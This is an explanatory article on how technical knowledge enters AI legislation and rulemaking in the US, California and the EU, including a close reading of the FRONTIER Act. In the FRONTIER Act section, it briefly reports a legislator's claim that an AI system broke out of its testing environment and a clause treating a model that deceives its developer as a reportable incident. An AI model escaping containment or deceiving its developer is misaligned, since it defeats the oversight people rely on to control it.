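# How technical expertise enters AI legislation and rulemaking

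## Where technical choices are made in a law, and how to judge them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set duties for the companies that build AI systems and for the organisations that use them. The European Union has one broad statute, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no federal law that broad, and Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures each regulate parts of the field. Laws in all these places include technical provisions, which are clauses that depend on a fact about how the technology works, such as which software counts as an AI system, how much computation brings a model under a duty, or what an audit for bias has to measure. Few legislators are engineers, so the knowledge behind these provisions has to reach them through a channel, meaning their staff, civil servants, companies, campaign groups, academics or standards bodies.

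Training compute, a term that recurs in these laws, is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly single additions or multiplications. The usual rule of thumb for a language model is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The measure is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The AI Act presumes a higher class of risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, since better data and design have let some small models outperform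 much larger ones.

The AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A model is one component of a system. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that combined the GPT-3.5 model with a chat interface and other software. The Act places the most capable GPAI models in a "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties.

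### Congress and the federal agencies

Only a Member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill in the US Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), Members and their staff typically take a policy idea to nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office, who help turn it into statutory language. These attorneys are experts in drafting statutes, so someone else has to judge whether a definition of "AI system" makes engineering sense.

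Federal agencies often help make these technical choices. Congressional staff send them draft bills and get back anything from a conversation to a marked-up text, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. Officially this is "technical assistance" and does not express the agency's policy. But ACUS concedes that the line between technical assistance and policy is blurry, and that staff who ask for technical help often want an expert's opinion of the bill itself. The legal scholar Shobe interviewed fifty-four agency staff who work on legislation, and they described deep involvement in writing and reviewing statutes before enactment.

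Once a Member has introduced the bill, a committee chair decides whether the committee takes it up. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly and submit longer written statements, though a bill can advance without one. The text changes at the markup, the meeting where committee members vote on amendments. The chair picks the text for that meeting and may put forward a new draft. Davis and Rybicki (2025) explain in *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* that a committee can also report an amendment that replaces the whole bill. So a definition that witnesses criticized in detail at a hearing may later be replaced by one that nobody testified about.

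Members have little opportunity to fix a definition on the House floor. Most bills that get there pass under a procedure that allows no floor amendments, and for the rest, the majority's Rules Committee usually decides which amendments Members may offer. Senators have more freedom, and their amendments usually do not have to concern the bill's subject. The two chambers must then agree on identical text, by trading amendments or through a conference committee of members from both, before the President signs or vetoes it.

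Many statutes leave the technical detail to an agency. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 regulations that agencies issued in 2025. Agency staff write these rules and can consult others first, through informal conversations or a request for information (RFI), which asks for input but doesn't oblige the agency to respond to it. The formal procedure is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, usually allows 30 to 60 days for comments, collects them in a public file called a docket, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency must base its conclusions on the evidence in the record, not on the number of comments for and against, and must respond to the major criticisms.

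The law also limits how much a good comment can achieve. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains this doctrine as a balance between an agency's freedom to respond to comments and the public's right to know what the agency is considering. If an agency proposes labels for AI-generated images and commenters persuade it that labeling AI-generated text matters more, it may well have to publish a further proposal and take comments again.

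The White House also reviews significant rules. Agencies must send them, first in draft and again in final form, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), and generally need its approval. OIRA has up to 90 days for each review. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) describes the review as a means of presidential control over policy and a way to involve other agencies with an interest in the rule. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to the independent regulatory agencies. OIRA had an estimated 58 full-time staff that year to cover the whole government, so any deep knowledge of AI will mostly have to come from the agencies it consults.

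### A state legislature: California

States do this work with far fewer people than Congress, which has roughly 15,000 legislative staff. In its 2021 census of legislative staff, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) reported 2,000 to 3,000 each for California and New York, and 300 to 499 for Colorado.

In California, anyone can propose an idea for a bill. Attorneys in the state's Office of Legislative Counsel draft every bill and amendment, but an outside group or its lawyer may have written the first version, according to Capitol Weekly's *An orientation for lobby day*. The legislator who agrees to carry the bill is called its "author", whoever wrote it. After a wait of about 30 days, the bill goes to one or more policy committees, whose staff publish an analysis of what it would do. At the hearing, usually two witnesses speak for the bill and two against, while other supporters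 and opponents give only their name and position. A technical objection is therefore more likely to have an effect in a letter, which has to arrive about a week before the hearing for staff to reflect it in their analysis.

At least three-quarters of bills also go to a fiscal committee. The other house then repeats the process. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains that if the second house changes the bill, the first must agree to the changes or the two form a joint committee. The governor can then sign or veto the bill. From 1993 to 2025, governors received an average of 1,105 bills a year and vetoed 194 of them, so an author who wants a signature has good reason to listen to the governor's advisers during drafting. State agencies may then fill in the detail through regulations.

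### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first full draft of nearly every EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then amend it in parallel. According to the European Parliament's guide to the procedure, the responsible parliamentary committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads work on the bill until the procedure ends. Shadow rapporteurs from the other political groups coordinate their groups' amendments. Anyone proposing a better definition will want to reach one of these few members.

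A technical definition can change considerably while a law is being negotiated, as the AI Act's definition of an AI system did. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered software made with any technique on an attached list, which the Commission could update later without reopening the Act. In December 2022 the Council deleted the list and wrote into the definition that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Parliament also deleted the list, in June 2023, but stayed closer to the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definition was written for a non-binding recommendation. The Act as adopted covers a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy", as Parliament wanted, that "infers" how to generate its outputs, an idea from the Council's text. The rules on general-purpose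 models were added later in the process. The Commission's proposal had no such category, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Council was finishing its position.

Parliament and the Council settle their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the four-column document they work from, which has one column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise. Staff of the three institutions deal with most technical points in separate meetings before the political sessions, where the main bargaining happens. The Commission has no formal vote at this stage, but it gives the other two technical support, so its specialists stay involved with the text. There were 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. When a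 deal reaches the full Parliament, members can still propose amendments, but adopting one would mean renegotiating with the Council, which makes late corrections unlikely.

The specific tests and numbers used to apply the Act may be set after its adoption, in documents that neither Parliament nor the Council drafted. The Commission publishes guidelines on how to read the Act. Experts and companies help write voluntary codes of practice, such as the July 2025 code for GPAI models. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

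### Influence and soundness

A channel influences a provision if the wording would have been different without it. A provision is sound if its wording is technically correct. Influence and soundness are separate, though people who write about lobbying often confuse them. A company's lobbyist may supply a better definition than the drafter's own, and an independent academic may persuade a committee to adopt a metric that measures nothing useful.

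Influence is the harder of the two to establish because it is a claim about what would otherwise have happened. For example, the Council used the word "infers" in 2022, the OECD added it to its revised definition in 2023, and it is in the final Act. The OECD may have followed the Europeans, the Europeans may have settled on the word because the OECD had adopted it, or both may have chosen it independently because they faced the same problem of separating AI from ordinary software. The three texts alone are not enough to determine which happened.

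*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) sorts the methods political scientists have used to measure influence into three groups. Process-tracing follows one decision through its documents and participants, which gives a detailed account of that case but a poor basis for generalising. Studies of "attributed influence" ask people who they think was influential, so they partly record reputations. Studies of preference attainment compare what groups wanted with what the law contained. Dür finds shortcomings in all three, but also thinks it is a mistake to exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence.

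His own team later applied the preference method to 70 Commission proposals and more than 1,000 interest groups. According to scilog's *The single market of interests*, business groups did far less well than one might assume. However, the method cannot distinguish a group that won its argument from one that happened to agree with the majority. It also gives no credit to a group that lost on paper but headed off something it feared more.

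The same difficulty affects claims of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of research have shown agency decisions to be associated with industry interests, but that scholars still struggle to show that capture occurred, or to what degree. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) apply this warning to AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, noting that a rule matching one group's wishes may have other causes. They are particularly concerned with information capture, in which a regulated party gains control through the volume or complexity of what it submits.

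How much anyone can show about influence on a law depends on the records, which differ by stage. US rulemaking leaves the best ones, with a proposed text, dated comments, a final text and the agency's published reasons. Even there, an agency's citation of a comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues report from earlier work that about two-thirds of such citations accompany no change in the binding text. California's committee analyses record who supported and who opposed a bill. The four-column documents used in EU trilogues would show which side gave way, but the EU's General Court has criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes, and without those the reasons are mostly lost. ACUS calls the exchanges between Congress and the agencies "obscure". Finding no sign of influence in Congress is therefore much weaker evidence that there was none than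 finding no sign in a rulemaking docket.

### Four tests, and a clause to try them on

Readers can judge whether a provision is technically sound from its text and some knowledge of the technology, without knowing who asked for it. Four tests are enough: whether anyone can measure what the provision refers to, whether it matches the harm it is meant to prevent, whether the people it binds can comply, and whether lawmakers can revise it as the technology changes. An invented clause illustrates these tests: "Anyone who publishes text generated by AI must label it as AI-generated."

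A clause that requires labels on AI text has to distinguish it from human text, but ordinary use blurs the line. Someone might use a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter, or rewrite half of a report that a chatbot drafted. Two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether either counts as AI text. Enforcement is harder still, because an inspector who finds an unlabelled paragraph on a website has only the text as evidence. The inspector must then rely on detection software, so the drafter should know how often it is wrong before writing the clause.

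The harm to be prevented is presumably deception, such as fake reviews or messages from an invented person. But "text generated by AI" also covers weather summaries and product descriptions that mislead nobody, and it leaves out fake reviews written by people. The people most intent on deceiving are also the least likely to comply. A narrower clause, covering text that poses as a particular person's words or experience, would fit the harm better, though inspectors would find it harder to apply.

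*Compliance.* Compliance depends heavily on who bears the duty. A newspaper can add a line under an article, but a shopkeeper who pastes in a supplier's paragraph may not know where it came from. The real counterpart, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, puts the duty on the providers of generating systems, who at least know what their own systems produce, and requires a machine-readable mark. As adopted in 2024, it also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing and requires robust marking only as far as that is technically feasible. These limits ease the grammar problem and some of the engineering problem. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market. Plain text is still hard to mark, since a user can copy the words and leave any attached data behind.

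*Revision.* If a statute prescribes the exact label, only the legislature can change it. If it sets the aim and leaves the method to an agency, a code or a standard, the method can change sooner. Article 50 of the AI Act partly takes the second approach. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions both Commission guidelines and a voluntary code on marking AI content. Amending the Act is slower. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, and the Official Journal published the result on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Eight months is quick for an EU law, but it is a long time in AI. Easy revision also gives companies less certainty and reopens the text to influence through every channel.

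Some scholars would not write technology-specific rules at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that such rules are brittle, that they entrench the incumbents who help shape them, and that procedure has become so heavy that agencies avoid updating them. He would rely on general law, such as the law of fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case. This is a strong argument against the labelling clause as written, because a forged letter from a bank is fraud whoever or whatever composed it. The argument is weaker for a case like ten thousand machine-written posts that cheat no identifiable person but make an opinion look popular. A legislator concerned about such posts will probably still want a clause, but a different one.

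## Members, staff, fellows and support agencies in the US Congress

A technical question in Congress usually goes to one assistant who also covers several other subjects. In Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office, for example, one legislative assistant handles emerging technologies, labor, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. That assistant came through TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices. Many staff have no technical training. Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. He says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that people on Capitol Hill come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

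### How an office answers a technical question

When a Member wants to know whether a bill should cover every large AI model or only those trained with an enormous amount of computation, the Member's legislative assistant will probably start with the Congressional Research Service. Its analysts answer by phone or in a confidential memo and explain the options without recommending one. The assistant may also ask an agency for technical assistance, call an academic or two, and read what advocacy groups have sent. The assistant summarizes all this in a short memo with a recommendation. The Member decides, and Legislative Counsel drafts the clause. The person who suggests the computation threshold is therefore often a generalist relying on a few conversations, and nobody publishes a list of the people consulted.

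Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill much of the gap in staff knowledge, with messages that suit the sponsor. These briefings can be accurate and still mislead by leaving things out. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also makes its money by selling chips. An office that asks Nvidia about rules on chip sales will get an expert answer from an interested party, and the staffer has to know enough to ask about what the answer leaves out. Some training exists for this. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff, and FAI has a fellowship for mid-career conservative staff.

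Hearings put expert opinion on the public record, but often in a form that is hard to turn into law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government could license and test models above some threshold of capability. To write this into a bill, a drafter would have to know which capabilities count, who measures them and with what test. There is no agreed scale of capability that a statute could cite, which is one reason why bills on advanced models tend to set thresholds by training compute.

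Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", which were closed to reporters. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Senators mostly listened. In May 2024 the organisers published a policy roadmap, which endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development and left the legislation to the committees. The senators who went probably learned something, but it is hard to trace a definition or threshold in any later bill to the forums, partly because they were held in private.

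### The Office of Technology Assessment and its partial successor

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. The full report went to the committee that requested it, and every Member could see a summary. Some requests got a quick answer, while others led to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Transformer, OTA produced about 750 reports over its 23 years.

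Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who argued for a revival in a 2018 paper with Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. Even $100 million is tiny beside federal spending. Kosar says the obstacle is political, because voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue otherwise.

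The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. The team writes long technology assessments, including some on generative AI, and two-page explainers for Members who need the basics quickly. It also audits federal science programmes, which OTA did not do. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

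Members have started to write GAO studies into AI bills. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would have GAO report on rules that hold back AI, on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on liquid cooling in data centres. GAO would write these reports after the act passed, so they would help Congress with later laws.

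A revived OTA would not settle every technical provision either. Its full assessments often took more than a year, and a report sets out options, so somebody still has to turn one of them into a clause. The better argument for reviving OTA is that staff from both parties could check a company's claim with the same people. Kosar says legislators need a "broker" who can tell them what others are leaving out. Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out.

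### Fellows

Fellowships give congressional offices specialists whom the offices do not have to pay. Three programmes matter most for AI. TechCongress recruits early and mid-career technologists. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in federal agencies and Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and usually requires a doctorate. In 2023 it added a "rapid response" cohort of six fellows for AI.

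The three fellowship programmes work in similar ways. Donors fund each programme, which selects its fellows, gives them some training in how government works and pays them a stipend. The fellows then interview with congressional offices until they find a mutual match. For about a year, sometimes longer, they do much of what a legislative assistant does, such as writing memos, preparing questions for witnesses, meeting companies and campaigners, and commenting on bill text. Afterwards, some leave for industry, a think tank or an agency, and others take a job in Congress.

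By the end of its 2025 class, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them, a little over a quarter, had moved into full-time congressional jobs. Of the five newest fellows, two went to committees and three to the offices of individual Members. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits. These figures are the programme's own, and the 35 includes anyone who took a staff job, however long they kept it. Still, that is a good share, given that congressional offices could rarely match a technology company's pay.

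The fellows' effect on the law is much harder to establish. TechCongress lists job titles and portfolios, which show that a fellow was close to the drafting, but nobody seems to have documented an AI provision that a particular fellow wrote or corrected. This is partly because staff give the credit to the Member and keep their markups private. The nearest evidence is about staff in general. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) found that Members with more experienced legislative staff tended to be more effective lawmakers. But those staff were experienced in Congress, which an engineer on a one-year placement is not, and effective Members may simply find it easier to keep good staff.

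Critics of the fellowships object mainly to who funds them. In 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the AAAS cohort. Critics of Horizon said its fellows steered Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from harms AI was already causing. Critics of the AAAS cohort objected that companies were paying for people who worked on the rules for those companies.

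The programmes reply that donors don't direct the fellows, who take their instructions from the offices that host them. This is probably true, but a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk will tend to fund programmes that attract people with the same worry, so it can influence the advice offices receive without instructing anyone. The host office limits this effect because it can choose a different fellow or ignore the advice. Kosar sees the fellowships as broadly good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

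The June draft responds to these worries with one rule. Before an outside fellow could do AI work for an agency, the fellow and the agency's head would both have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The rule covers agencies, so fellows in Congress could continue to work as they do now.

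### AI tools and the drafting office

Staff now also get technical text from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarises an investigation by Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who interviewed eight current and former officials connected with the House Office of Legislative Counsel. Congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and four staffers told Politico that the practice is becoming routine in the House. One person who has advised the office on the technology said its attorneys spend more time repairing these drafts than they would writing a bill from scratch.

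The office was already busy. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as Members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. It now has 78 attorneys, so the same load would mean about 390 bills per attorney over two years. The number of attorneys has risen 59 percent since the 116th Congress, but their average experience has fallen 22 percent, and 58 percent have served less than a decade.

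Most errors in AI-drafted bills are small but have large effects. A defined term that changes slightly between two sections of a statute can alter who has to comply. An attorney who drafts from a staffer's plain description knows what the staffer wants, but one who receives a finished-looking bill has to work out which phrases the staffer meant and which the chatbot supplied.

The problem is worse for technical provisions, because Legislative Counsel checks the law but not the engineering. A chatbot asked to define "frontier model" will produce a fluent definition, probably close to the wording of existing laws. If the staffer can't tell whether it is a good definition, it may pass through the whole process without anyone judging it. Claude and ChatGPT are also products of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that such a bill would regulate. There is no evidence that either tool slants its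 drafts, but a careful office would still want a person to check the key definitions.

### The Great American AI Act

A few Members of Congress can judge a technical clause themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video game company. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was an executive at a technology company before she ran for office. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing it. The draft was 269 pages long and covered AI in schools and the workforce as well as the most advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

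Much of the draft's text came from elsewhere. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* traces the draft to the work of the House AI Task Force, which Obernolte co-chaired, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says it also incorporated several earlier bipartisan bills. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) found that some of the duties on developers to publish safety information came almost word for word from SB 53, a California law. Bullock, a lawyer who works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written because it would override too many state laws. So two technically able Members mostly chose and adapted definitions that others had written, which can be a sensible use of expertise because developers already have to work with the borrowed terms.

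Reactions to the draft were mixed. McGuireWoods reports that the House Democrats' own commission on AI found it inadequate, and safety groups attacked the section on state laws. On 23 July the sponsors, with two more Members from each party, introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill kept the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, but changed other definitions.

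| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a frontier model and has revenue above $50 million | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to |
| Large developer, which must publish a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Developer that must hire a licensed verifier | Every large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
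| Catastrophic risk | Deaths, injuries or damage above a set level | The same, from a single incident |
| Reportable safety incident | Leaves out a model that deceives its developer | Includes this, under conditions |
| Updating the definitions | Yearly recommendations from 2028 | The Commerce Department may raise the thresholds and reviews them every two years |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with state laws and notes, among other differences, that the draft lacked the words "single incident" and a clause on deception. The July bill has both. Bullock had urged the sponsors to override only the state laws that the federal rules would replace, and the July bill moves close to that. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce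 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Evidence of outside influence on a bill is rarely stronger than this, and it is still thin. Anyone who compared the draft with the California law could have spotted the same gaps, and an office that invites comments on a draft has no duty to publish the comments it receives. Bullock also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Trahan's office had indicated that it might agree, but the July bill dropped the subject.

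LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral on 23 July to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and no action since. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats, Trahan's party, will then control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a new version may well lean towards what they wanted.

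#### Can anyone measure it?

The compute threshold works fairly well here because a developer can count its own operations. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. This closes a loophole, since developers now do a lot of training after the first run.

The standard for safety is much weaker. The largest developers must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If one verifier puts the chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people at one in a thousand each year, that is ten expected deaths a year, which the benefits of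 a widely used model would probably outweigh. A second verifier who puts the chance at one in ten would expect a thousand deaths a year and may well fail the same model. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which verifier is right. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which the sponsors may not have intended.

The June draft had a similar problem in a less dramatic provision. Employers announcing mass layoffs would have had to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI. A company that buys new software, loses a client and reorganises a department in the same year can't really work out that percentage. A much sounder section would have required the Labor Department to publish employment forecasts with a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and to check their accuracy later. Anyone could test those forecasts, because about six in ten outcomes should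 fall inside the range.

#### Does it match the harm?

The spending tiers put the duties on the companies with the most resources and keep small firms out. But each tier requires both high spending and high revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trains an extremely capable model but sells almost nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, however much it spent, because its revenue would be under $50 million. It would still have to report serious incidents, but even a model used only inside a laboratory can escape control or help someone build a weapon. A simple fix would be to apply the tiers to high spenders whatever their revenue.

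The "single incident" wording makes the harm easier to identify but also narrows it. If a model helped 30,000 unconnected thieves steal $50,000 each, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, above the bill's $1 billion threshold, but no single theft would come close to it. This may not be a flaw, because the bill's sponsors wanted a law about disasters and ordinary criminal law already covers theft.

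Rep. Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced. The bill makes "loss of control" of a frontier model a reportable incident, so it would probably cover such a case. But its definitions do not explain the phrase, and a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it shut down within minutes.

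#### Can developers and regulators comply?

The timetable looks unrealistic. The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must issue three sets of rules through notice and comment within 180 days of enactment. If the White House treats the rules as significant, the comment period and OIRA's two reviews alone could take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the proposals and read the comments. OIRA can finish its reviews before its time limit, but the Under Secretary would first have to hire staff. Large developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so late rules would leave them little time to adjust.

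Verifiers may be scarce too. They need deep knowledge of frontier models and must also demonstrate independence from the AI industry, where most people with that knowledge work. The sponsors seem to have expected this, because the bill requires GAO to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence.

Developers in the middle tier need only an annual audit by a third party, who does not need a licence. The bill requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence" who follows "generally accepted" approaches. Bullock had criticised nearly identical wording in an Illinois law as too vague, arguing that auditors paid by the companies they audit will compete to be lenient. The July bill does bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, which helps. But few generally accepted methods exist yet for auditing the safety of frontier models, so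 two honest auditors could do very different work and both comply with the law.

#### Can it keep up with the technology?

The Under Secretary must review the rules on safety frameworks every year, and must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but it only allows the thresholds to be raised. Greater algorithmic efficiency lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model were trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law.

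The clause that grants this power also contains a drafting error. It refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no subsection (l). Since l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, somebody probably changed the definitions from letters to numbers and missed the references. A court would very likely work out what Congress meant, and a committee can easily correct the error if someone notices it.

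## Public comments on US rules and requests for information

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of its detail to Commerce Department rules, and anyone could comment on the proposed versions. Public comment is the most open way to take part in US regulation. A chip designer, a trade association or an illustrator can submit comments, which usually appear in the public docket. How carefully an agency must consider them depends on whether it has proposed a binding rule or only asked for information.

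### What an agency owes a commenter

An agency has to respond only to significant criticism of a proposed rule, which courts generally take to mean comments that would require a change to the rule if they were correct. Suppose an agency proposes that employers test hiring software for bias on at least 30 applicants, and a statistician submits a calculation showing that 30 is too few to tell bias from chance. The agency can keep the number, but it has to explain why. If it ignores the point, an affected company or campaign group can ask a court to strike the rule down. The judges check whether the agency considered the problem and gave a reason that fits the evidence, but they don't decide the statistical question themselves.

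An agency has no duty to respond to a comment that only condemns the rule, however many people send it. Lawyers who expect to sue file long, specific comments for this reason and because courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency. This rewards technical detail, but it also favours people who can afford to produce it.

Commenters on an RFI have almost nothing to enforce, because there is no rule for a court to review. NIST, the federal standards institute, collects comments on its voluntary frameworks on similar terms, as the European Commission did for its Code of Practice. RFIs do have one advantage for outsiders, which is that the agency has no proposed text to defend and the logical outgrowth doctrine doesn't require it to stay close to its first idea. A good suggestion may well have more effect at this stage than later, but the person who made it will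 have trouble finding out whether it did.

Some binding rules don't go through the federal public comment procedure. Congress has exempted export controls from it, so the Commerce Department can put a control into force and invite comments afterwards. Cities have their own procedures, and New York City's includes a public hearing.

### What commenters send

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI companies accountable and received about 1,450 comments. According to *Where are the good policy ideas?* by Imbue, an AI company that also commented, individuals sent 1,262 of them, non-profits 76, corporations 52, industry groups 31 and academic groups 27. Individuals mostly wrote about lost jobs, copyright, discrimination and deepfakes. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation,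 and only Imbue opposed it. Imbue's main complaint was that companies proposed audits and transparency reports without naming the harm these would prevent. Imbue is not a neutral source, because it prefers liability to audits, but anyone can check its complaint against the docket.

Tran and colleagues later did a much larger study of the evidence in comments. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for consultations about AI and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that had led to an official response, such as a report or guidance. From the 13,698 comments in these dockets, they removed those shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and extra attachments, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, then sorted these into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources. Because longer comments cite more, they compared groups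 at equal comment length.

Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group but cited less than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, a trade association's nearly seven, and a university's or civil society group's more than nine. Individuals averaged two or three. Just over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, a fifth to research articles and 6 percent to legal sources. Trade associations cited law about three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their trade associations.

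Universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the business rate according to the paper's text, but at 8.16 times according to its chart. The text and chart also differ on civil society groups' use of research (3.47 and 3.39 times the business rate) and government bodies' use of government documents (3.33 and 3.41). The text's three figures are correct for the fitted model, since they follow from the coefficients in the appendix. For universities, the appendix gives a coefficient of 0.348 and a further 1.711 for citing research, and e raised to the sum of the two is 7.84. These differences don't change the conclusions. The appendix also lists 26 dockets where the text has 40, probably because the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

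About 42 percent of the cited research articles were preprints, meaning they had not yet passed peer review when cited. The share was similar across groups after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Citing preprints is normal in AI research, where a two-year-old journal article may describe models no longer in use, but agencies that use the comments will often be relying on work that has not been peer reviewed.

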